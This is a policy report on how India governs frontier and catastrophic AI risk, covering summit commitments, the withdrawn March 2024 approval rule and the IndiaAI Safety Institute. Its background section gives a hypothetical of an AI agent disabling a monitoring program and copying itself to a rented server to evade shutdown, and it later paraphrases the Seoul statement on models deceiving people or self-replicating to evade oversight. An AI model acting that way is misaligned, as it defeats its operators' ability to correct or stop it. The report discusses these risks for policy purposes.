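# How India's AI governance treats frontier and catastrophic AI risk

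## Background: frontier AI risk and how India governs AI

India has no law specific to artificial intelligence (AI). The central government governs AI through non-binding guidelines, laws passed for other purposes, and industry regulators, such as those for banking and telecommunications. For years, ministers defended this approach as right for a country that wants AI to spread fast. Since mid-2026 they have said a law may be necessary, but by the end of November the government had not published its consultation paper.

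Most of what India has done so far concerns harms from the everyday use of AI, such as deepfakes, biased decisions and mishandled personal data. The most capable systems, which a small number of mostly foreign companies train and offer worldwide, raise different concerns. This report covers how far India's guidelines and institutions address those concerns, and what India could do, through law or negotiation, to change how the companies behave.

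### The risks in question

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, and a frontier developer is a company that trains such models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A model that counted as frontier in 2023 may be ordinary by 2026. India endorsed a similar definition when it signed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The signatories identified particular safety risks at the "frontier" of AI, which they defined as highly capable general-purpose models that match or exceed the best of the day, along with narrower systems whose capabilities could cause harm.

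Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on a very large scale. For example, a model might be able to identify and correct an amateur's mistakes at each stage of growing a dangerous virus, allowing him to succeed where he would otherwise have failed. This example is invented, but the signatories had similar risks in mind. In a passage that Out-Law News quoted, they named cybersecurity and biotechnology among the fields that especially concerned them. The UK government's press release on the declaration quotes their warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional".

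Loss of control occurs when an AI system acts in ways its operators don't intend and they cannot reliably correct or stop it. For example, a company might give an AI agent (a model that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools) the job of cutting the company's computing bill. If a monitoring program slowed the agent down, the agent might switch the program off and start a copy of itself on a rented server. Staff might notice and shut down the first machine, but the copy would keep running.

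Deployment harm comes from the use of an AI system in a particular setting, and real cases already exist. Singal (2026), in *How India is trying to balance innovation and safety*, describes an AI-generated advertisement from 2025 in which India's finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, seemed to endorse an investment plan. People who clicked on the link landed on a fraudulent trading platform.

These categories partly overlap. Loss of control describes how things go wrong, while "catastrophic" describes the size of the damage. An agent can escape its operators' control and do no more harm than running up a bill, and a terrorist can do enormous damage with a model that follows every instruction. Deployment harm doesn't require a frontier model. Singal recalls that Amazon dropped an AI recruiting tool in 2018 after finding it biased against women. That was years before anyone could buy access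 to a general-purpose chatbot.

### Why the distinction matters for policy

The authorities and the platform can act against the fake advertisement without knowing how the model behind the video was developed. Police can pursue whoever made it under the criminal code. The platform that carried it also has duties. Since February 2026, platforms have had three hours to take down AI-generated content once a court or competent authority flags it, according to The Pioneer's *Time has come for separate AI law, says IT Secretary* (2026).

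The same logic applies to a company that buys AI for its own business. On 30 October 2026, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines that would hold telecom providers responsible for the outcomes of their AI systems, even those supplied by outside vendors, according to TelecomTalk's *TRAI Proposes That Telcos Track Customer Reports of AI Harm* (2026). Because TRAI already regulates these providers, it can question a company in India and protect that company's customers without having to regulate the vendor.

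NDTV's *India Needs Sector-Specific AI Rules, Not Omnibus Law* argues that the law should address specific uses of AI and let each regulator set the standard for its own field, because AI in healthcare raises different concerns from AI in advertising or credit scoring. This seems right for harms from deployment, since a banking regulator understands loans better than any AI authority would.

The argument weakens when the danger is in the model itself. The virology tutor has the same abilities whether the amateur reaches it through a bank's chatbot or a programming tool, and neither the bank's regulator nor anyone else who supervises a particular use has reason to look for them. The developer creates such abilities in training, often without knowing beforehand what they will be. The Bletchley signatories acknowledged that frontier capabilities "are not fully understood and are therefore hard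 to predict". Somebody has to test for them, and at that stage the developer has the model.

A regulator whose authority begins when an Indian business puts a model to use would also be too late to prevent some harms. Even before release, a model can do harm if thieves steal it or if it acts outside its limits on the developer's own computers. If the developer publishes the model's weights (the learned numbers that make it work), anyone can keep a copy, and a later ban won't retrieve it.

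There is still a respectable case for starting with deployment harm, because Indians are losing money to deepfakes now, regulators have limited staff, and catastrophic harm from AI remains largely a forecast. The *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2025), from the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), accordingly calls for a risk framework built on "empirical evidence of harm". But a harm that has not happened yet leaves little such evidence, and waiting for more could mean waiting until a catastrophe occurs.

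### Who does what in India

MeitY is the lead ministry for AI policy. It wrote the rules for online platforms and appointed the committee that drafted the Guidelines, and any AI bill will probably start there. Sector regulators, not MeitY, supervise the industries that use AI: the Reserve Bank of India (RBI) for banking, the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) for financial markets, TRAI for telecommunications, and others for sectors such as insurance. In the Guidelines, MeitY undertook to govern AI applications through these regulators and "not to regulate the underlying technology itself".

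Cybersecurity has its own agencies. The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), an official summary of the framework, describes the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In) as the national agency for responding to cyber incidents and issuing threat advisories, while a separate centre protects critical information infrastructure. CERT-In matters for frontier risk because its statutory powers over cybersecurity incidents apply across industries. If an AI system breaks into a computer network, CERT-In has an interest whoever owns the network.

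The government funds AI development through the IndiaAI Mission, for which it has earmarked Rs 10,371 crore (about 104 billion rupees), according to Singal. Much of the Mission's work is giving Indian researchers and start-ups cheap access to graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips used to train and run AI models. Its shared pool passed 38,000 GPUs by February 2026, according to the Press Information Bureau, and 45,000 by June, according to Mint's *AI governance* (2026), a review of the year by a fellow of the Observer Research Foundation, an Indian think tank. The Mission also houses the IndiaAI Safety Institute, which the government announced in January 2025 to research, test and advise, without regulatory powers.

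To coordinate this work, the drafting committee proposed an inter-agency AI Governance Group with an expert committee beneath it. MeitY set up both in April 2026, according to Mint, and named the senior body the AI Governance and Economic Group. Regulators meanwhile continued to issue their own guidelines. The RBI issued draft guidelines in June on how lenders should manage the risks of their models, and CERT-In published guidelines in November for auditing the security of AI systems. Mint's reviewer notes that these measures differ in scope and enforceability, as one would expect when each authority works from its own statute.

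India has no single AI law, and in 2023 the government told Parliament that it was not considering one. In the Guidelines it released on 5 November 2025, MeitY wrote that a separate law "is not needed given the current assessment of risks", because existing statutes already covered many of the harms and new burdens might stunt a young industry. S. Krishnan, the ministry's top civil servant, repeated in December that no such law was being prepared.

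The official line then shifted quickly. Krishnan told reporters in July 2026 that the time had probably come to look at separate legislation. On 8 October he said that "existential risks are laid out far more explicitly" than before (Hindustan Times, *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month*). Two weeks later the minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the risks of AI had "crossed a threshold" and that India should come up with a law (Hindustan Times, *Govt to issue consultation paper on a new AI law*).

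It is less clear what sort of law this would be. In late November, NDTV's *AI Liability Framework, Safety Institute* quoted unnamed officials who spoke of filling gaps in existing legislation rather than creating a standalone regime, which is hard to reconcile with the minister's remarks. On 25 November, Krishnan was still promising the consultation paper "shortly", according to Asianet Newsable's *MeitY Secretary Confirms Government AI Regulation Papers Coming Soon*. Until Parliament passes a new law, India has only the Guidelines and its older laws.

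### A very large user of other countries' models

OpenAI (2026) reported more than 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in India in February 2026. In November, the company's India head, Prabhjeet Singh, said that India now had more weekly users than any other country and that its audience had doubled since January, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Executive Says India Is ChatGPT's Largest Market by Weekly Users* (2026). In NDTV Profit's *What Makes India ChatGPT's Biggest Market?*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that more people use ChatGPT in India than in the United States. All of these claims come from the company, and Singh gave neither a starting figure nor a current total. A current total of around 200 million weekly users would be consistent with the February figure and the reported doubling, but that is an inference.

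In *How do Indians use ChatGPT?*, Khandelwal (2026) analysed data that OpenAI released in October and found that about half of Indians using ChatGPT for work asked it to carry out tasks for them, both in July 2024 and in September 2026. People aged 18 to 24 accounted for more than 52% of Indian use in July 2024, but every other age group has gained share since.

Singh himself spoke of the difficulty of turning Indian usage into paid subscriptions. If India's many users bring in little income, being the largest market may not give the country the power to set terms.

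India is much weaker on the supply side. Foreign companies, mainly American and Chinese, still build and control most of the foundation models, cloud services and core software that Indian businesses rely on. Singal points out that this exposes the country to export controls and other restrictions on access. Hosting models in India only partly helps because, as industry roundtable participants noted in Free Press Journal's *India's AI Sovereignty Push Gains Pace*, a domestic data centre still runs on imported GPUs.

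The government is funding alternatives through the IndiaAI Mission, which has selected 20 Indian foundation models for support. One of them, Chariot-1, launched on 25 November 2026 and generates text and speech in English and ten Indian languages. Its makers stress that it is cheap to train and that a customer would need few separate models. That could be very useful in India, but it is a different goal from matching the most capable models in the world. For now, the dangerous capabilities that might worry an Indian official will mostly emerge in other countries' laboratories.

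### Five questions to ask of any instrument

Guidelines, statutes, summit declarations and company promises are hard to compare because they differ in legal force but often share the same vocabulary of "safety" and "trust". Five questions help determine whether an instrument covers frontier risk. Each question also has a practical part, because coverage on paper matters less when the developer is abroad and no Indian authority can make it comply.

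1. Does it single out models by capability or computing power? A rule that covers all AI equally will either burden a small start-up with duties meant for OpenAI or ask very little of OpenAI. Computing power is the easier test, since a developer knows roughly how much it will spend before training begins, but it is a rough stand-in: better methods get more ability out of the same chips. Capability is closer to the actual danger and takes agreed tests to measure. Sources told NDTV Profit for *AI Models May Need To Pass Tests Before Launch* in November that the government was weighing separate safety requirements for the most powerful models, which would be a change of approach for India.

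2. Does it require developers to assess dangerous capabilities before release? The usual term is pre-deployment evaluation. Testers might check whether a model can find and exploit flaws in real software, or whether it gives useful help to someone making a weapon. Tests for bias or factual accuracy are worth having and would reveal neither.

3. Can anyone outside the developer test the model? A company that marks its own work has reasons to be generous. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024), in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes*, recount that companies used to brief officials on the risks of their frontier models, and that at Bletchley the participating companies committed themselves to independent testing. By June 2024 the UK's institute had tested five models without having any regulatory powers. Such access depends on the company's consent, and a government that cannot compel it needs to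 offer something in return.

4. Must serious incidents be reported, and by whom? TRAI's draft has four grades of severity and would oblige telecom providers to tell the regulator about the top two, including incidents during testing. That duty binds the provider in India. If an agent escaped its limits during a training run in California, a rule of this kind would not bring the news to Delhi.

5. Can anyone order a halt or withdrawal? Vaishnaw said in October that there must be "some equivalent of stopping things if they go out of control", and Hindustan Times remarked that he did not say who would hold the switch. The European Union's AI Office has legal powers under the EU's AI Act, whereas many safety institutes can only advise. For a model that a foreign company runs from servers abroad, the order easiest for India to enforce would be one cutting off users in India. That might protect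 them from a faulty product, but the model would still exist, and its developer could go on training it.

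## 2023 to January 2025: the Bletchley Declaration and the short-lived approval rule

### What India signed at Bletchley and Seoul

India was one of 28 countries that, together with the European Union, agreed to the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023. Britain had called the summit to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Rajeev Chandrasekhar, then the junior minister at MeitY, spoke for India at the summit.

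The Bletchley Declaration addresses loss of control in one phrase. In the text that the UK government published, the signatories warned of substantial risk from deliberate misuse and from "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning roughly that a capable model might not do what people meant it to do. They also wrote that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, and encouraged them to be open about how they planned to measure and reduce harmful capabilities.

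The governments that signed the Bletchley Declaration offered developers only encouragement, and none promised to require testing. They agreed to identify risks together and to build policies, testing tools and public-sector expertise, and they accepted that approaches might differ with national circumstances. India and the other signatories could therefore sign without changing their laws. India's later preference for voluntary measures breaks no promise made at Bletchley, but its government cannot test a frontier model and so still has expertise to build.

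Six months later, at the AI Seoul Summit, ministers from 27 countries, including India, and the European Union agreed on a much more specific statement. The *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity*, dated 22 May 2024, describes two ways a model could pose severe risks. The model might give terrorists or other non-state actors meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons. Or it might evade human oversight by getting round its safeguards, by deceiving people, or by copying and adapting itself without explicit human approval. The statement refers to a model's "capability or propensity" to evade oversight, and testers can check for both, by seeing whether a model can escape supervision when told to try and whether it tends to do so without being told.

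The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which a model's risks would be severe without precautions. They hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

The ministers recognised that each government had a role in setting up frameworks to manage the risks of frontier models "in our respective jurisdictions", including their deployment and use. On a natural reading, that covers the use of ChatGPT in India. But they mentioned external evaluations only for models developed in their own jurisdictions. Since nearly all frontier developers are outside India, the country had accepted a role in managing the risks of these models once they were in use there, but almost no role in getting outsiders to test them beforehand.

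India's agreement to the statement was more than a courtesy, since not every government at the ministers' sessions agreed to it. *Results of Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Internal Affairs and Communications, Nishida Shoji’s participation* (2024), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, lists China as attending those sessions, but China is not among the countries that agreed.

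India did not join the agreements that leaders had made the day before, however. The Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) lists ten countries and the European Union as parties to the declaration. The same eleven endorsed the UK government's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024) and based an international network of AI safety institutes on it. India had no such institute at the time. Mohanty and Bharadwaj took India's support for the ministers' statement as a sign of political appetite for one, and the Indian government announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025.

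### The permission clause of March 2024

Between the two summits, MeitY told companies to get the government's permission before releasing certain AI models. The demand lasted two weeks.

The approval rule began with a dispute over Google's Gemini chatbot. In February 2024, Gemini answered a question about Prime Minister Narendra Modi by saying that he had been accused of implementing "fascist" policies, according to PYMNTS's *India Warns Tech Companies Against Releasing ‘Unreliable’ AI*, citing Reuters. Google replied that it had addressed the problem and that the tool "may not always be reliable" on politics and current events. Chandrasekhar responded on X, "'Sorry Unreliable' does not exempt from law." A general election was a few months away, and the Internet Governance Project, an academic research group, saw the rule as part of growing scrutiny of foreign technology companies before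 the vote.

On 1 March, a week after the minister's attack on Gemini, MeitY issued an advisory, *Due diligence by Intermediaries / Platforms under the Information Technology Act, 2000* (2024). In Indian law, an intermediary is a company that stores or carries other people's information, such as a social network, a search engine or a web host. The advisory's central clause allowed companies to offer "under-testing / unreliable" AI models, generative AI, software and algorithms to users on the "Indian Internet" only with the "explicit permission of the Government of India", and only after labelling the output as possibly unreliable.

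Officials set no threshold of computing power, capability or number of users in that clause. As written, it covered a spam filter in beta as well as the next version of Gemini. Officials also did not say what counted as reliable, which tests would satisfy them, or how a company should apply for approval.

The rest of the advisory was about content. Platforms were to prevent anyone from using AI on their systems to share unlawful material, and to ensure that the systems did not permit bias or discrimination or threaten the integrity of elections. Companies whose tools could produce deepfakes or misinformation were to mark the results with a permanent identifier so that investigators could trace them. Companies had 15 days to report what they had done.

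MeitY relied for its authority on the Information Technology Act (the IT Act), the country's main law on online activity, and the due-diligence rules made under it in 2021. It cited no provision that allowed it to license software. The ministry wrote that companies were failing in their duties under the rules and warned that violating the Act or the rules could lead to prosecution. Intermediaries must also follow the rules to qualify for safe harbour, the protection from liability for what users post.

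### Whom it covered

The advisory was addressed to "all intermediaries / platforms", but ministers narrowed it over several days. CoinGeek's *India exempts startups in new regulation on releasing AI tools to public* quotes posts in which Chandrasekhar wrote that the permission requirement was only for "large platforms" and "will not apply to startups". On 4 March his senior colleague, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said that the advisory was not binding but insisted that no untested AI model should be made public, as Rediff's *AI Model Testing* reported.

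Tripathy (2024), in *Analysis*, pointed out that a minister's posts on social media have no statutory effect, and that neither the Act nor the rules define "platform". Tripathy advised every intermediary, whatever its size, to take into account the version that replaced the approval rule until the ministry formally clarified the matter.

In practice, the ministry sent the advisory to eight services or companies, which Business Today's *New advisory of MeitY* (2024) lists as Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Google and YouTube, Twitter, Snap, Microsoft and LinkedIn, and ShareChat. They were on the list as large social media intermediaries, and all had received an earlier advisory on deepfakes in December 2023. The list included Google "for Gemini" and Microsoft "for OpenAI", so the government reached OpenAI through Microsoft, an OpenAI investor that owned LinkedIn. Anthropic, which had no social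 network, was not on the list.

### Reaction and retreat

Start-up founders immediately objected to the approval rule. Aravind Srinivas, the chief executive of the AI search company Perplexity, called it a "bad move by India", according to the Indian legal site IPRMENTLAW (2024). The American investor Martin Casado also criticised it. Sinha (2024), in *The Many Questions About India's New AI Advisory*, called the advisory a "rushed foray into AI regulation".

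Lawyers had two main complaints about the permission clause. The first was that the ministry lacked the power to impose it. Tripathy judged it arguably an overreach, because nothing in the IT Act empowered the ministry to create a licensing system. The second was that nobody could have complied, because India had no testing standard, certification or recognised laboratories for showing that a model was reliable. IPRMENTLAW argued that the surviving labelling rule for unreliable models seems to apply to every model, since no AI company can guarantee that its product is fully reliable.

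On 15 March, MeitY replaced the advisory. Companies no longer had to get permission or submit a status report. They still had to label unreliable models, keep unlawful content off their systems, guard against bias and threats to elections, and mark synthetic material that could be used as misinformation. JSA's *Revised MeitY Advisory on deployment of AI models*, a law firm's note, adds that the December 2023 advisory remained unchanged.

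The Indian Express' *Centre scraps requirement to seek its nod before launching ‘untested’ AI* quotes the ministry's new wording, which now named foundation models (the large general-purpose models on which other products run) and "further development on such models". The ministry described frontier technology a little more exactly in the same sentence in which it gave up control over its release, asking only that the models be labelled.

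Nachiappan (2024), in *India's Nimble AI Approach*, interprets the reversal favourably, as evidence of "nimbleness and agility" in a government that was moving towards self-regulation. But the ministry might not have needed to reverse course so quickly if it had first worked out what "unreliable" meant.

### Wrong answers or dangerous abilities

Officials proposed the permission clause because they worried that models would give wrong, biased or unlawful answers, particularly about politics and before an election. The clause superficially resembles frontier regulation because the government would have had to approve a model before release.

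Greater reliability can make a model more dangerous. The imaginary model that coaches an amateur through growing a virus is dangerous because its advice is correct. Its developer could have tested it for months, shown that it was very accurate, and concluded that it needed no permission. A pop-up warning that the answers might be wrong would not have reduced the danger either.

The clause on unlawful content is slightly more relevant, because it might have applied to a user who posted the instructions on a social network. But it gave nobody a reason to check beforehand whether the model could write them. The duty to seek permission arose only when a company offered a model to Indian users, so it would not have covered loss of control during training, such as a model escaping supervision on its developer's own servers.

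Vaishnaw's remarks were broader than the text. He told reporters that any AI model "should be properly tested" before release and gave citizens' safety as one reason. Pre-deployment evaluation is based on the same principle, and if the ministry had developed it, India might have had the start of a real policy. But the ministry would have had to decide what to test for, and it had named only reliability, bias, elections and unlawful content.

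### Does the episode show that India could require approval?

The March 2024 episode supports the claim that the ministry could identify the companies behind two of the leading chatbots, make a demand of them, and expect an answer. Google had responded to the complaint about Gemini within days, without any order. Companies have reason to respond to the government of a country with that many users and an election coming. The episode does not support the stronger claim, which someone arguing for a licensing law today might make, that India has already licensed AI.

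The episode is weak evidence that MeitY had the legal power to require approval before launch. The responsible minister said that the advisory was not binding. *India's foray into regulating AI*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, also states that advisories "do not constitute binding rules under Indian law". MeitY withdrew the clause just as the 15-day reporting deadline expired, so it never punished a company for launching without permission, and no court had to decide whether it could.

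The best argument that the approval requirement was binding is that companies could lose safe harbour by ignoring it, but safe harbour depends on due-diligence rules that did not require prior permission. In a 2024 written answer to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house of Parliament, the government said that companies that failed to observe the December 2023 advisory would be in breach of those rules. That advisory was about prohibited content, which the rules already cover. If ignoring any advisory were a breach, MeitY could make almost anything compulsory by advising it. Tripathy similarly argues that the second March advisory may not bind anyone by itself, but that a company that ignores it could breach the rules it explains.

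The threat of losing safe harbour may also not have worked on AI developers. According to Hindustan Times (2025), the subcommittee that later drafted the government's AI governance report thought that AI providers cannot claim safe harbour by default. If so, officials could not have put pressure on them by threatening to remove it, though providers without that protection might be more exposed to ordinary lawsuits. Tripathy thought that the rules would apply directly to OpenAI if ChatGPT counted as an intermediary. Other developers would be affected mainly through contracts, as platforms using their models demanded audits, warranties and compensation for losses.

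To run a real approval system, MeitY would need published standards, an application procedure and a legal power that it did not have in 2024. Tripathy contrasts the first advisory with the American executive order of October 2023, which required developers to give the government their safety test results but did not require a licence. Requiring disclosure would have demanded less of developers than requiring approval, and would have been more useful to a ministry with no laboratory of its own. The surviving version of India's advisory asked for neither disclosure nor approval.

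### The draft report of January 2025

On 9 November 2023, a week after Bletchley, MeitY formed a subcommittee to work out how India should govern AI. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads a university department of data science and AI, led the subcommittee, which worked under an advisory group chaired by the government's principal scientific adviser. MeitY published the subcommittee's draft report in January 2025 and took comments until 27 February, according to the government's IndiaAI portal.

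The subcommittee argued that regulation imposes costs on everyone, so "the risk of harm has to be real and specific" before regulation is worth discussing (quoted in Storyboard18's *MeitY releases AI governance guidelines report*). It left open whether the state should regulate the technology or its applications, and said the answer would change depending on what was needed to reduce harm.

Whether this covers catastrophic risk depends on what "real" means. If it means that the harm has already happened to someone, most frontier risks don't qualify. But a laboratory result can also be real and specific. If testers find that a model gives a novice working help with a pathogen, the risk is much more than speculation, even though nobody has died. The thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul would have been a way to distinguish such risks from speculative ones.

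The subcommittee's practical proposals fit the first reading better. It recommended an AI incident database, run by a new technical secretariat, to collect problems "experienced in the real world" and help officials avoid repeating them. Such a database would help more with problems like faulty loan decisions than with catastrophic risk.

The closest thing to a frontier-model policy among the recommendations Storyboard18 lists is that the secretariat should persuade industry to voluntarily adopt "baseline commitments for high capability/widely deployed systems". This treats capability as a reason to handle some systems differently, but the slash suggests that wide deployment alone is enough, so a weak chatbot with 50 million users would qualify alongside a frontier model with a few hundred.

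The subcommittee also proposed a permanent inter-ministerial committee, which could have mattered for foreign developers. The committee would make sure that the government knew enough about AI systems from private companies that do not currently deal with any regulator, and that someone assessed the risks of those systems. A company that trains models in California and sells access over the internet fits that description. But the subcommittee also warned against regulatory overreach, and officials who rely on a company's goodwill see only what it is willing to show them.

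Much of the report was about other matters. Rishikaa and Singh (2025), in *MeitY has issued a Report on AI Governance Guidelines Development*, describe its review of gaps in existing law, which covered subjects including cybersecurity, copyright, bias and competition. The Secretariat's *MeitY's AI Regulation Report* describes the report as exploratory, with many questions and few clear answers. Tech Policy Press' *India's AI Governance Guidelines Report* identifies at least three separate approaches to regulation in it. One was to follow risks through a system's whole life, from development to use, which in principle would cover what happens before release.

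Some Indian policy thinkers were already considering loss of control at this time. Amlan Mohanty, who co-wrote the essay on safety institutes, wrote a separate paper on self-regulation after interviewing more than a dozen experts. He lists loss of control, malicious use and threats to national security among the factors that should decide which uses of AI are suitable for self-regulation. The experts disagreed over whether to classify the risks of models, of applications, or of both. Mohanty also suggests making voluntary commitments a condition of public contracts and of funding from the IndiaAI Mission. That would give Indian start-ups a strong reason to sign, but a frontier developer that doesn't need the Mission's money could decline unless it badly wanted government contracts.

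### Paris, February 2025

While the consultation was still open, Modi co-chaired the third summit in the series with French President Emmanuel Macron. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* describes the summits' move from "safety" in Britain and South Korea to "action" in Paris.

The ministers in Seoul had wanted proposals on severe-risk thresholds for this meeting, but Krishnan, the MeitY secretary, told reporters that "the emphasis has been on innovation-driven AI," according to The Tribune's *India keen on innovation-driven AI, its responsible use*. He said India had backed the leaders' statement on inclusive and sustainable AI and had made a commitment on public-interest AI. He spoke only in general terms about possible harms and how to mitigate them, according to LatestLY's report of the same title. He also announced that India would host the next summit, which gave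 the government a chance to set the agenda.

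## 2025 to 2026: the mandate and condition of the IndiaAI Safety Institute

Shortly before the Paris summit, the Indian government promised to build the testing expertise it had lacked at Bletchley and Seoul. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the IT minister, announced an AI safety institute on 30 January 2025, according to the Government of India's *Media Interaction on IndiaAI’s safe & secure indigenous AI model* (2025). Officials later invited partners to join it, gave it a long list of duties in the Guidelines and advertised for a director. As of October 2026, it had apparently still not been formally created.

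### Established, or being established

Vaishnaw made the announcement at an event mostly about building AI, where he also offered researchers access to more than 18,000 GPUs and invited proposals for Indian foundation models. IndiaAI's *India Takes the Lead* (2025), an article from the ministry division that runs the IndiaAI Mission, says the institute "will be set up" under Safe and Trusted AI, one of the Mission's seven spending programmes.

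On 9 May 2025, IndiaAI invited organisations to become partners and wrote that the institute "has been established". It later extended the application deadline from 9 June to 9 July. In the Guidelines that November, MeitY called the institute "recently established".

Other official statements are hard to reconcile with this. In February 2026, the official summary of the MeitY framework listed the institute among the new bodies that the Guidelines recommend establishing. A government release of 27 July described it as already set up, according to Ease My Prep's *Safe & Trusted AI Pillar under IndiaAI Mission Strengthens Citizen Trust* (2026), a summary for civil service exam candidates. Two days later, the government stated that the institute "was being established", according to Prashant Mali, a Mumbai lawyer quoted in Free Press Journal.

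Mali gives the date of that statement but doesn't identify the document. It may be one of the written replies on AI that ministers gave Parliament that month. Financial Express' *58 centres of excellence, 543 data and AI labs* (2026) covers a reply that the government publicised on 29 July, but focuses mainly on training centres and uses of AI in government. The contradiction between the two July statements therefore rests on second-hand reports and is weak evidence on its own.

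But later reports support Mali's version. In Hindustan Times on 1 October 2026, the policy researcher Rudra Chaudhuri wrote that the ministry had advertised for a director in May, more than a year after the announcement, and urged the government to get the institute "up and running". Six days later, Business Standard's *India must be part of AI safety regulation talks* (2026) reported that further projects would follow the institute's "formal constitution".

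Officials most likely say "established" to mean that the government has decided to have an institute. On this reading, IndiaAI had a spending programme, some research grants and a call for partners, all under the institute's name, but the institute apparently still had no director and no staff who could test a new model.

Hindustan Times' *India AI Mission gets new CEO*, from June 2026, reports that the top post at the Mission itself had also been vacant since Abhishek Singh left the ministry. Singh had attended the announcement of the institute and served on the committee that drafted the Guidelines. His successor, Saurabh Vijay, took on the Mission in addition to his existing job running the authority behind India's national biometric identity system.

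### The hub and its cells

The institute has a hub-and-spoke design, in which a small hub within the IndiaAI Mission hands out work to partner organisations. MeitY suggested in the Guidelines that the hub should have its own secretariat for research, drafting and training.

IndiaAI set out how this would work in its call for partners. An organisation applies and names the areas where it could help. If IndiaAI selects it, the organisation sets up an "IndiaAI Safety Institute Cell" on its own premises. The institute then assigns work to each cell according to the partner's expertise, and can revise the assignment as needs change. A university with a strong speech laboratory, for example, might host a cell that checks how voice assistants respond to medical questions in Tamil.

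Universities, research bodies, start-ups, companies, trusts and government agencies could apply if they had technical expertise in AI and the necessary infrastructure. This approach is sensible because India's AI researchers work in many institutions, and a cell lets them contribute without leaving their jobs for a government salary.

The design is less obviously suited to testing frontier models. A developer that shares an unreleased model will want to know who can use it and where the results go, and each additional cell is another place from which the model or results could leak. The results can also be hazardous, since a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen would help others attempt the same work. The eligibility rules seem broad enough to admit the Indian subsidiary of a frontier developer, so the institute would also need firm rules on conflicts of interest.

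The institute could still do frontier testing by giving all of its most sensitive work to one secure cell and leaving the others to study languages, bias or deepfakes. But it would have to choose that cell deliberately, and IndiaAI has apparently not published a list of the partners it selected. Chaudhuri says only that the plan "has drawn a range of proposals".

### What the mandate allows

In the call for partners, IndiaAI gave the institute four tasks:

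- research on Indian tools, benchmarks and measurement systems to reduce AI risks
- India-specific frameworks, guidelines, commitments and protocols for governing AI
- training and awareness programmes
- strengthening "India's preparedness for next-generation AI systems"

Only the last clearly points towards frontier models, and it is also the vaguest. Preparing for next-generation systems could mean testing them for dangerous abilities, but it could also mean running a training course for civil servants. The research task could cover a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) for cyberattack skills, and the "commitments" could include promises by frontier developers, but IndiaAI did not say that it had either in mind. It described the institute's overall purpose as protecting citizens from "any harm from the use of AI", which fits a fraudulent chatbot better than a model that escapes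 during training.

MeitY added ten suggested functions in the Guidelines. Several are broad enough to cover frontier models if the institute's leaders want them to.

| Suggested function | Could it cover frontier models? |
|---|---|
| Coordinate with agencies and regulators on AI safety | Yes, for example with CERT-In on cyberattack abilities |
| Analyse emerging risks and gaps in regulation | Yes, and this is the clearest opening |
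| Draft guidelines, codes, standards, metrics and testing frameworks | Yes, including tests for dangerous capabilities |
| Advise on voluntary efforts to reduce risk | Yes, if frontier developers cooperate |
| Forecast AI's impact and study online safety, privacy, data, labour and competition | Partly, through forecasts of what AI will be able to do |
| Promote tools for reducing bias, testing fairness and explaining decisions | Barely, apart from research on explaining how models work |
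| Form public-private partnerships on tools for police and for transparency | Possibly, if a frontier developer were a partner |
| Train people in AI safety | Only by building general expertise |
| Represent India in international forums | Yes, through joint testing with other institutes |
| Give the governance bodies risk assessments, news of industry compliance and policy advice | Yes, if the assessments include frontier risks |

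Oddly, none of the ten items on the list is to test models. The institute would develop "testing frameworks", which someone else might then use. The omission may be a drafting accident, since MeitY wrote just above the list that the institute "should test and evaluate AI systems for risks". Still, a director could fulfil most of the list by spending the whole budget on standards and training.

Under MeitY's plans, the institute would also write guidance notes on how existing laws apply to AI developers, and could work with police on using incident reports to protect critical infrastructure such as power grids and nuclear plants. A small institute would struggle to employ both enough lawyers to explain the law and enough security engineers to test a model's ability to break into a network.

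The institute now shares part of its mandate with an expert committee formed in April 2026. The committee would assess emerging capabilities and identify risks and regulatory gaps, according to officials cited in Business Standard's *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies, tech oversight*. The IT ministry's secretary heads the committee, whose members include two senior academics and representatives of industry associations. Under the Guidelines, the institute was supposed to supply the committee with risk assessments. Without them, the committee has to rely on its members' knowledge and on what companies and foreign institutes choose to share.

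The institute cannot make companies cooperate. In December 2025, the junior IT minister, Jitin Prasada, told the Rajya Sabha that the Guidelines introduce no independent audits or new oversight bodies (Press Information Bureau, 2025). Mali told Free Press Journal that the institute "can study the fire" but that India still needs a fire code and an emergency brake.

### Thirteen projects and a small budget

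The most tangible work under the Safe and Trusted AI programme is a set of 13 research projects. IndiaAI had selected eight by the January 2025 announcement. For a second round, it sought proposals on watermarking, ethical frameworks, risk assessment, stress testing and deepfake detection. It received more than 400 and chose five, according to an October release from the Press Information Bureau (2025).

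Ease My Prep names seven of the 13 projects. Three detect fakes:

- Saakshya, a deepfake detector from the Indian Institutes of Technology (IITs) in Jodhpur and Madras
- AI Vishleshak, which looks for forged audio and video
- a system at IIT Kharagpur that spots cloned voices in real time

The other four are on different subjects:

- reducing bias in medical AI, at the National Institute of Technology in Raipur
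- training models without pooling people's private data, at IIT Delhi
- making AI used for security explain its decisions, at the Defence Institute of Advanced Technology
- machine unlearning, which means removing particular information from a trained model, at IIT Jodhpur

The government has described the full set more generally. In a written reply to Parliament in July 2026, Vaishnaw also listed algorithm auditing, AI forensics, risk assessment and the security of generative AI, Goel reports in *Govt to support 20 indigenous sovereign AI models under IndiaAI Mission*.

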